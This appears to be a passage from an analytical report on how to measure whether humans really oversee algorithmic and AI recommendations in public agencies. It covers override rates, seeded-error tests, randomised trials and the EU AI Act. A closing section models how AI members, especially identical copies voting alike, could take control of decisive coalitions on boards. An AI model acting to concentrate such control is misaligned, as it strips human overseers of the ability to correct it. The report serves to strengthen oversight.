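Political scientists faced the same ambiguity when they asked whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, took on oil producers, cereal manufacturers and advertisers who targeted children. By 1979 many people saw it as a runaway agency. Those who believed that agencies run themselves usually cited as evidence that Congress seldom held hearings about them and gave little attention to their budgets and appointments.

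Weingast and Moran pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that this evidence also fits close control. Congressional committees can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments, have their staff monitor it informally, and reserve public hearings as a punishment. An agency that understands this will comply, and the more effective the threat is, the less often Congress has to carry it out.

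Counting hearings could not settle the question, so Weingast and Moran tested whether the FTC's choices followed the preferences of its Senate oversight subcommittee. They measured those preferences with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives each senator. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer-credit law when the subcommittee was more liberal. Nearly all of the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The agency could not drop its existing cases quickly enough, and the hearings and sanctions followed. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) sets out the formal model and the full test.

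Their conclusion is open to dispute. According to *Moe*, a set of study notes on adambrown.info, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories show that Congress could control agencies, not that it does. The FTC and the subcommittee might also have been responding to the same changes in public opinion.

Still, officials may rarely overturn AI recommendations because oversight has worked. Developers may retrain a system on officials' past corrections, and a vendor may adjust it to keep a contract. Either change would bring the recommendations closer to what officials want, so they would overturn fewer of them.

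The FTC study relied on changes in what the overseers wanted, and an auditor could do the same. If a ministry became more lenient towards claimants but officials kept signing as many AI-recommended refusals as before, the low override rate would not be a sign of control.

### VioGén and the 95 per cent figure

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks each item on a form as present or absent, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels, each with a standard set of protection measures. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues explain that the version in use until 2024 relied on classical statistics rather than AI. Officers using it were still in much the same position as someone who reviews an AI recommendation.

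The best-known finding about VioGén is that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases and overrode it in 5 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces this figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, gives the figure without a date and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) cites the Eticas audit for the figure.

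The system has changed since 2014. A new protocol in March 2019 almost doubled the number of high-risk cases, and VioGén 2 replaced the system in January 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the new version drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to gather information about the woman's circumstances. Officers may treat the new version's scores differently, so the 95 per cent figure is historical evidence. Agencies that publish an override rate should state the period and software version it covers.

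The 5 per cent also includes only increases in the risk level, because officers could not lower it. This rule has a good reason, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death. But it also prevented officers from correcting overestimates, which can matter because judges may use VioGén when deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial.

VioGén's accuracy left room for a well-informed officer to improve on its scores. The team behind VioGén tested it in 2017 using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which violence recurred than to one in which it did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén achieved between 0.658 and 0.8, so it ranked between a fifth and a third of such pairs wrongly. These fractions are not error rates in the sense of *e*, because a low estimate can be reasonable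 even if violence follows. Few officers, however, had specialist training. The Guardia Civil, one of the two main national forces, had 654 people in its specialist teams in 2017, while nearly 30,000 officers and other staff across the country had access to VioGén.

A score that police accept can also affect decisions by other officials. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and VioGén rated the risk as low. AlgorithmWatch reports that a judge, relying partly on that rating, refused to bar him from seeing their two young daughters. Seven months later he killed them. A police override rate would count this case as one accepted score, without showing the score's influence on the court.

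### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The algorithm was a simple scoring rule, not AI. The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of the unemployed were in the profile for those furthest from work, which offered almost no help. Counsellors had the final say and could change the profile.

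Counsellors hardly ever changed the profiles that the system assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labour ministry figures from 2015 showing changes in 0.58 per cent of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew that they could.

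Staff accepted at least 96 per cent of the profiling tool's results, but this did not mean they thought it was good. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The software's design helps explain why: a counsellor could accept a profile without giving a reason but had to type a justification to change it. An on-screen warning told counsellors that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

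In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. If writing a justification took another five minutes (the studies do not give a time), changing one profile would have used up the time for the next interview.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee the algorithm. It argues that a common explanation for over-reliance on machines, the limits of human attention and judgement, is incomplete. If so, warning counsellors not to trust the computer too much would have achieved little without changes to the caseload and the justification rule.

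The official figure also left out some of the counsellors' influence. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor would enter "too much competition" for a homeless person who lacked only an address, and poor job-search skills for one whose problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people got the lowest profile whatever their automatic score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that caseworkers sometimes entered data to influence the result. When a counsellor chose answers to get a particular profile, the software recorded that the counsellor had accepted its recommendation, even though the counsellor had in effect made the decision.

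The ministry had much more influence than the counsellors. Internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show officials adjusting the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 in the second and 20 in the third. Officials later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, a change they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people, more than a tenth of the unemployed. The actual shares turned out differently. Officials did no statistical analysis of what individuals needed or of their chances of finding work. The documents suggest that the ministry was ruling the job centres through the algorithm, though an observer who had only the override rate might have concluded that the algorithm itself was ruling them.

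### Why child welfare workers depart from scores

Transcripts of officials at work can help explain an override rate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers considered 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. In a randomised trial, some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A statistical model calculated the score from 460 pieces of information in administrative records.

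The teams with access read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In one, a team that had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to say that somebody needed to talk to the family. Across the reports, the scores had no statistically significant association with the decisions.

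Caseworkers gave several reasons for going their own way:

- The score relied on history, so it could be too low for a family with no record and too high for one with many old reports. One team declined to investigate despite a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.
- They suspected the model of giving too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, when they cared about whether the drinking endangered the child.
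- The model lacked context. It did not use the new report at all, so it could not register an injury described there, and it could not judge whether a parent in the middle of a divorce was a reliable witness.

Some of these reasons were good. The training materials explained that the score left out the current report. But caseworkers also misunderstood the tool. Several assumed it used parents' criminal records, which it did not, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. They also questioned only the scores they disagreed with and said the others made sense, so at least some of their reasons may have been rationalisations.

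The study did not test whether the caseworkers or the scores were right more often, so the caseworkers' independence may have helped or harmed children. Swedish evidence in the next section shows that overrides can make outcomes worse. The study also covers only one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

Douglas County also shows that some AI output has no override rate. A caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The tool recommended neither investigating nor closing the case, so there was nothing to overturn. An analyst could treat every score above 10 as advice to investigate, but the override rate would then depend on the analyst's choice of cutoff.

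The order of events in these meetings suggests a better measure. Polish counsellors saw the computer's answer before they had to commit themselves to one, whereas the Colorado teams formed a view first. An agency could copy this in a random sample of cases by asking officials to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. If *d* is the proportion of cases in which the two differ, and *y* is the proportion of those disagreements in which the official gives way, then

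override rate = *d* × (1 − *y*)

provided that officials do not overturn recommendations that they initially agreed with. One office might disagree with the AI in 3 per cent of cases and never give way. Another might disagree in 15 per cent and give way four times out of five. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent, but officials in the second office are abandoning their own judgement in 12 per cent of cases.

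This method is useful for discretionary decisions because it doesn't require anyone to establish the right answer. It takes extra time, and people may defend a view more stubbornly once they have written it down. It also works poorly if the AI selected the facts in the file.

### What to record beside the rate

Records of overrides need to include the direction and size of each change. Suppose officials in a benefits office overturn 5 per cent of recommendations, and every change turns "pay" into "refuse". Those officials are not correcting any of the AI's mistaken recommendations to refuse. Size matters because a simple count treats raising a case from the lowest risk level to the next the same as raising it to the highest.

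The reasons officials give for overriding recommendations help show what they disagree with. If they often write that the AI overlooked a document, the software has a fault. If they write that it applies a rule too strictly, they are disputing policy, and someone with authority over policy should hear about it. Reasons can also expose bad overrides. The Polish ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. A change on those grounds might correct a false statement, or it might reflect a counsellor's dislike of the person.

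Review time is most informative when it includes the spread as well as the average. The Colorado teams averaged about 12 minutes per report, with a range of one to 40, and were quickest on the clear-cut cases. In Poland in 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes or less. The two tasks differ too much to compare their averages directly, but reviewers who spend two minutes on every file are probably not giving the difficult ones enough attention. Software timers can also overstate review time, because a file may stay open while its reviewer is away.

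An auditor can estimate the time available for each review without timers, using only staffing records and case counts. If ten officials each have 400 minutes a day for reviewing and the AI sends them 2,000 recommendations a day, they can spend at most two minutes on each, on average. If each case included a 90-page medical file, that limit would show that most reviews could not be careful. A more generous limit would not prove that they were.

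Finally, an auditor should compare the clicks, typing and approvals needed to accept a recommendation with those needed to reject it. Eticas recommends that Spanish police add a written justification to VioGén's score. If officers had to explain agreement as well as disagreement, accepting the score would no longer be easier, although they might soon paste in stock phrases. An agency could also drop the justification requirement in randomly selected offices. If overrides rose there, officials had accepted some earlier recommendations because disagreeing took more effort.

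### When there are too few people to review

An override rate can also mislead if officials review only some of the recommendations. When they check a tenth of the cases and overturn 5 per cent of those, the rate across all cases is 0.5 per cent. If budget cuts then halve the number of reviews, the overall rate falls to 0.25 per cent, even though the AI and the remaining reviewers have not changed. Agencies should therefore publish the share of recommendations that a human reviewed and explain how they chose which to review.

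Staff shortages make this a practical concern. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable". Will reports that he blamed a lack of resources and contract support, and wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. His conditions included minimal privileges for AI agents, strong risk management and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, a customs official at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

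Rojas was speaking about IT and security work, so his remarks are not evidence that AI decides farm payments or food aid without review. But an agency that cannot afford reviewers for its networks may have as much trouble affording them for its claims. If it stopped reviewing claims, it would have no overrides to count, and the public could not judge the quality of the AI from a reported rate of zero.

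### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require that people be able to override some AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers of systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively (summarised in Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

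These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amending law is now in force. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Bauer's examples include employment decisions, education and the administration of justice. The duties will apply to high-risk systems under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

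Article 14 sets no minimum override rate because it concerns what people are able to do. An office could comply without overturning anything if its staff were able to spot and reject bad advice, while one that overturned a tenth of its recommendations at random could fail. This is sensible, because a quota would encourage pointless changes. But regulators cannot easily observe whether staff have that ability. Bauer notes that regulators can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, but calls these steps a poor proxy for real oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should also require continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

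## Testing whether human approval changes the outcome

An experiment can show whether officials' approval matters, which the override rate alone cannot do. The tester changes what the AI recommends, or whether officials see the recommendation at all, and then checks whether the decisions change.

### AI influence

AI influence is the difference in the probability of a decision when the AI recommends it and when the AI recommends against it, on the same kind of case. For refusals of a benefit, it is

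P(refuse, if the AI recommends refusing) − P(refuse, if the AI recommends paying)

If officials refuse 90 per cent of claims when the AI recommends refusing them, and 20 per cent of similar claims when it recommends paying them, AI influence is 70 percentage points. It would be 100 points if officials followed every recommendation, and zero if they ignored the recommendations.

The cases have to be similar because a decent AI system recommends refusing the weaker claims, many of which officials would have refused anyway. Ordinary records therefore tend to exaggerate the AI's influence. Testers can get comparable cases by planting errors, studying software faults, showing the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases, or using offices that assign cases to officials at random.

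A test should also record whether the decisions were right, because the amount of influence the AI has doesn't show whether the official is deciding well. An official may be right to defer to a better-informed adviser, while one who decided by tossing a coin would be making poor decisions without any influence from the AI.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong recommendation that a tester places among real or mock cases to see whether reviewers notice. The tester starts with closed cases that have a known right answer, for example because several experts re-decided them independently and agreed. In some of these, the tester replaces the correct recommendation with a wrong one and rewrites the AI's reasons to match. The errors should resemble those the system makes, such as overlooking a doctor's letter or using the wrong year's income. The file must still contain the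 evidence that exposes the error, because otherwise reviewers could catch it only by luck.

The tester then gives the cases new names and dates and adds them to the ordinary queue over several weeks, in the usual format and with the usual time limit. Errors should be rare, because reviewers who find one in every third case will start looking harder than they normally do. Before the test begins, the tester also writes down what counts as catching an error. Correcting the outcome clearly counts, but sending the case to a supervisor without comment is less clear and needs its own category.

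Suppose reviewers correct 60 of 200 seeded errors. The catch rate, *c*, is 60 ÷ 200, or 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 24 and 36 per cent. With only 20 seeded errors the margin would be about 20 points.

This calculation assumes that each catch is independent of the others. If ten reviewers each handled 20 of the errors, one careless reviewer could miss all 20. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9 and the margin grows from 6 points to about 11. Spreading the same 200 errors over more reviewers would shrink the margin.

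A catch rate means little without the proportion of sound recommendations that reviewers reject, *f*. Suppose all 200 claims in the example deserved payment, and a second group of reviewers, chosen at random, saw the same claims with the correct recommendation to pay. If they wrongly refused four, *f* is 2 per cent. The first group refused 140 of the 200 claims, or 70 per cent, when the AI recommended refusal. AI influence on these claims is therefore 70 − 2 = 68 points, or in general

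AI influence = 1 − *c* − *f*

If the second group had also refused 60 claims, *f* would equal *c*, and the first group's 60 catches would be no evidence that reviewers were checking anything.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of the harm. If the AI is wrong in 500 of 10,000 real claims and reviewers catch 30 per cent of those errors, 350 people get the wrong decision. The estimate holds only if the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

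### Which errors people catch

People find some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

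Participants corrected 82 per cent of figures with garbled digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they corrected only 31 per cent, even though the rules were on the screen. At these rates, a tester who planted 180 garbled figures and 20 rule errors would report a catch rate of 77 per cent. With 20 garbled figures and 180 rule errors, the rate for the same people would be 36 per cent. Many public decisions depend on applying rules, so an agency that tests its reviewers mainly with garbled figures will overstate how well they catch the errors that matter in those decisions. It would be better to publish a separate rate for each type of error.

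Participants also made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was almost the same as the other group's. The Polish job centres had a more serious version of this problem, because counsellors there had to justify each change in writing.

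Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall. An office that lets its keenest AI users volunteer as reviewers may therefore end up with reviewers who miss more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75.

Auditors who rely on software logs may not be able to tell from review times when a reviewer has found a problem. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with correct ones.

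The participants were online workers whose decisions did not affect any claimant's income, and caseworkers may do better or worse. But the experiment is good evidence that a group of reviewers does not have a single catch rate.

### A language model's own mistakes

A tester who has an answer key can also use an AI system's own mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this with debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court must check that the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

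Human review was already weak before AI was used. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The sample is small, but it shows why an AI-assisted office should be compared with what people achieved without AI rather than with perfect review.

The researchers built an AI assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model much weaker than newer ones. For each requirement, the AI assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages from the filings. The researchers then trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them the AI assistant. Three research assistants had independently assessed every case, taking about 14 minutes per case, and their majority view served as the answer key.

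Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and worked about 26 per cent faster. In 18 evaluations, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 61 per cent of these and assisted students caught 94 per cent. Defects in the record of who owned the debt were harder to catch, and both groups found three out of six.

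Worledge and colleagues also separated automation bias from the difficulty of the question. When an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation, they checked how an unassisted student had judged the same requirement in the same case. If the unassisted student was also wrong, the question was probably hard, but if the unassisted student was right, the AI may well have misled the assisted one. They found a few possible examples of automation bias across most requirements, though the assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes.

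This is encouraging evidence about what people can do with a well-designed assistant, but weaker evidence about what court staff would do. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, and they used the assistant for a single session. Staff with four minutes per case might rely on it more. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

### When software fails by accident

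A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child-protection staff false risk scores, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used the records to study how staff responded.

From August 2016, staff on the county's hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. A statistical model calculated the score from official records. If the predicted risk that the child would be placed outside the home was high enough, a flag appeared, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The fault made some database searches return zero, so the model sometimes treated part of a family's history as blank. The researchers compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

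They first checked whether staff were using the tool. It had apparently changed which families the county investigated. After its introduction, the share of cases investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that should have been flagged and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest.

But staff also used their own judgment. They investigated cases that deserved a flag about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. They were more likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low than a family with the same true score displayed correctly. Those investigations also more often led to help for the family or the reopening of an old case, so the extra caution seems to have been justified.

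The results for false flags were less reassuring. Staff investigated the 41 wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, but these investigations were less likely to lead to anything. The need for a supervisor's approval may have pushed staff to go along with the tool, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

The fault did not affect cases at random, which weakens the comparison. Families whose scores came out too low may have been at greater risk for reasons that staff would have noticed anyway. Most cases that lost their flag still had fairly high scores, so the error was seldom obvious.

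Fogliato and colleagues suggest that staff may have coped because they knew what the caller had said, could look up the correct records themselves, and in many cases had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test which of these reasons mattered. If experience of working without the tool was what helped, staff hired later might do worse.

Any agency can learn from its own malfunctions in this way if it stores exactly what the AI displayed at the time. It also has to admit to the malfunction, as Allegheny County did.

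### Showing the advice at random

A randomised trial can withhold correct advice instead of giving wrong advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system rather than modern AI, converts the person's age and criminal record into risk scores, and a fixed formula turns these into a recommendation. Researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in randomly selected hearings.

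*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the tool's. The following rates of cash bail are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Tool recommended cash bail | Tool recommended release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the recommendation | 149 of 344 (43%) | 89 of 599 (15%) | 28 points |
| Judge saw the recommendation | 173 of 335 (52%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | 40 points |

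The first row shows why ordinary records exaggerate AI influence. The judge had not seen the recommendations, but there was still a gap of 28 points because the judge and the tool were both reacting to things like a long criminal record. Seeing the recommendation widened the gap by 12 points, give or take about 8. This is a reasonable estimate of the tool's influence if it would have moved the judge by similar amounts in both kinds of case. An auditor who had only the second row might have reported the tool's influence as 40 points.

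The judge agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its advice and in about 76 per cent after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have happened without the advice. The rate of cash bail rose only from 25 to 26 per cent, so the tool had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did.

Finding out whether the decisions improved is harder. If a judge demands bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the number whom the judge releases and who then behave well is 600 in the first group and 620 in the second. The groups are alike, so about the same number in each, *N*, would have behaved well if released. The judge therefore demanded bail unnecessarily from *N* − 600 people in the first group and *N* − 620 in the second. Nobody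 knows *N*, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the judge made about 20 fewer unnecessary demands for bail in the second group.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also estimate that the judge, who did not always follow the tool, made better decisions than automatically following it would have produced, mainly because the tool would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it.

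An average can hide opposite effects on different people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found tentative signs that the tool led the judge to avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for some women but to be stricter with men the tool rated as risky. If so, the overall change in bail rates would understate the tool's influence on the judge.

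Other courts seem similar. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Most of these tools use old statistical methods and produce little more than a score. A language model that writes out persuasive reasons could have more influence, and courts would need new experiments to find out.

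### Comparing officials who see similar people

The way some offices assign cases unintentionally creates something close to an experiment. At the Swedish Public Employment Service, jobseekers book a time slot for a remote meeting and get whichever caseworker the agency allocates. Caseworkers who often reject the algorithm's advice therefore see much the same mix of jobseekers as those who seldom do. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) used this allocation to study 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

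The algorithm predicted whether someone would find work within six months and recommended either an independent job search or a support programme. Caseworkers departed from its recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases on average, but the likelihood depended on the caseworker. If a caseworker's departure rate with other jobseekers was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a departure in a given person's case rose by about four points. The caseworkers were clearly not all rubber-stamping. An agency that found no such differences would have to check whether its officials all shared the same judgement or were approving recommendations without exercising any judgement.

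The departures did not help people find work. Each increase of one percentage point in a caseworker's departure rate went with a fall of about 0.105 points in the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months. Going from no departures to the average rate therefore lowered employment by

13.5 × 0.105 = 1.4 points

or 2.6 per cent of the average employment rate. After 12 months the estimated effect on employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although earnings were still about 3 per cent lower.

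The caseworkers sent more people to programmes, which can delay a job search for a while, but Rambjer finds that most of the loss came from which people they chose. They may also have been pursuing other goals. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16 per cent of immigrants and 7 per cent of natives, a wider gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending more natives, whose employment then fell. They also sometimes gave way to jobseekers who did not want to take part.

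Some of the overrides were well informed. When caseworkers kept people out of a programme because they expected them to find work soon, those people were 6.8 percentage points more likely than average to do so.

Swedish caseworkers therefore had real authority over these decisions, and their use of it made employment slightly worse. Supporters of human control cannot assume that more human influence always produces better results for the public. Whether to remove the caseworkers depends on how many lost jobs are acceptable for the sake of fairness between groups.

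### How habits change

A test in the first week of a new system may give a different result from one a year later. Officials may come to trust the AI too much, learn when to trust it, or start ignoring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

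Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's overall effect into an immediate effect, from using it for the first time, and a habituation effect, from having used it before. Suppose officials decide 80 per cent of cases correctly without AI, 86 per cent when they first use it and 78 per cent after a year. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −8 and the overall effect is −2. Someone who ran only a one-day trial would have recommended the tool. They also define a skilling effect, which is the change in people's performance once the tool is taken away.

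To measure these effects, they propose that some officials always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. The tester can then compare newcomers with experienced users handling the same flow of cases on the same day.

The Dane County trial instead showed or hid the advice case by case, so seeing it in some hearings could have changed how the judge decided the others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this type of design gives biased estimates if people grow more deferential or more dismissive over time. They note that Imai and colleagues found no sign of spillovers between cases in the trial but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

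The same doubt applies to the Los Angeles result, since the law students had no time to form habits. An agency should repeat its tests on a schedule and whenever it changes the model, because reviewers may carry their trust in the old model over to the new one.

### Testing without doing harm

Seeding errors in live cases could do real damage, because a claimant loses money if a reviewer misses a planted refusal and the letter goes out. Closed or invented cases avoid this, provided that the software stops them before they trigger a payment or letter. They still take up reviewers' time, so if an agency has a backlog, some real claimants will wait longer. Randomly showing or withholding the system's advice is usually safer, but withholding good advice can also hurt people, so a trial needs a rule for stopping early.

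Reviewers will probably find out that the tests exist, since agencies would normally have to tell staff or their unions. Knowing this may make them check more carefully, which would be useful, but they may also learn to recognise the test cases and check only those. There appears to be no published trial of seeded errors in live public casework, so nobody knows how quickly this would happen. An auditor can check for this by having experts re-decide a random sample of ordinary cases. If the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases, re-deciding 1,000 will reveal about 50 real errors. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the real ones, either they have learned to spot the tests or the planted errors were too easy.

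The same audit helps with errors that nobody thought to plant. Testers can add each newly discovered type of error to the next round, but the test will always cover new types only after the system has started making them.

A low catch rate may also mean that officials saw the errors but kept quiet, because correcting them meant doing extra work, getting a supervisor's approval or risking blame if the correction was wrong. The tester can check this by giving the same cases to another group of reviewers, who can mark anything doubtful anonymously and with one click. If that group marks 70 per cent of the errors while reviewers in the ordinary system correct only 30 per cent, training people to be more alert will achieve little. The agency would do better to make corrections easier and protect the staff who make them.

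## Who must agree, and who sets the options

Many public decisions need the agreement of several people, such as the members of a parole board, a court or a cabinet. Each member's influence depends on how many others must agree and on which options reach the vote, so testing members one at a time cannot establish who controls the body.

### Decisive coalitions

In social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, a decisive coalition is a set of participants who, when they agree, can settle the outcome whatever the others want. *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) formally defines a set of people *M* as decisive if, for any two options *x* and *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y* whenever everyone in *M* strictly prefers *x* to *y*, regardless of what anyone else prefers. The theory calls a person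 who is decisive alone a dictator.

A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any four members can settle a matter, but three are enough. The minimal coalitions therefore have three members, and there are (5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 10 of them.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, uses these coalitions to track how much collective control people have. It proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. The table applies the composition metric to the five-seat board as AI systems take over its seats.

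| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three, so an analyst who recorded only their number and size would see no difference between an all-human board and an all-AI one. With two AI members, every coalition still needs a human. With three AI members, one coalition needs no humans, and the two remaining humans can no longer pass anything by themselves. Control therefore shifts to the AI members when they gain a third seat, even though the number of human seats falls by only one at each step. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the composition of coalitions over time.

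### When AI members are copies

The table assumes that the AI members can disagree with each other. If the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide every vote, and the nine mixed coalitions in that row no longer matter.

Copies gain influence even before they have a majority. Suppose two of a board's five members are copies that always agree, and the three humans are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The copies' shared vote decides the result unless all three humans agree, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the copies are decisive 75 per cent of the time. Each human's vote is decisive only when the other two humans both oppose the copies, which happens 25 per cent of the time. On a board of five independent members, that figure would be 37.5 per cent. Each human has therefore lost a third of their influence, even though the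 copies still need at least one human's vote to win.

This could happen on a much larger scale. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate AI agents, at least at first, and so could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. An auditor should therefore check how often a body's AI members vote differently from one another, mainly in cases that divided the human members, since everyone tends to agree on the easy ones. Systems from different vendors may also vote alike, and human members of the same party can vote as uniformly as copies of one model.

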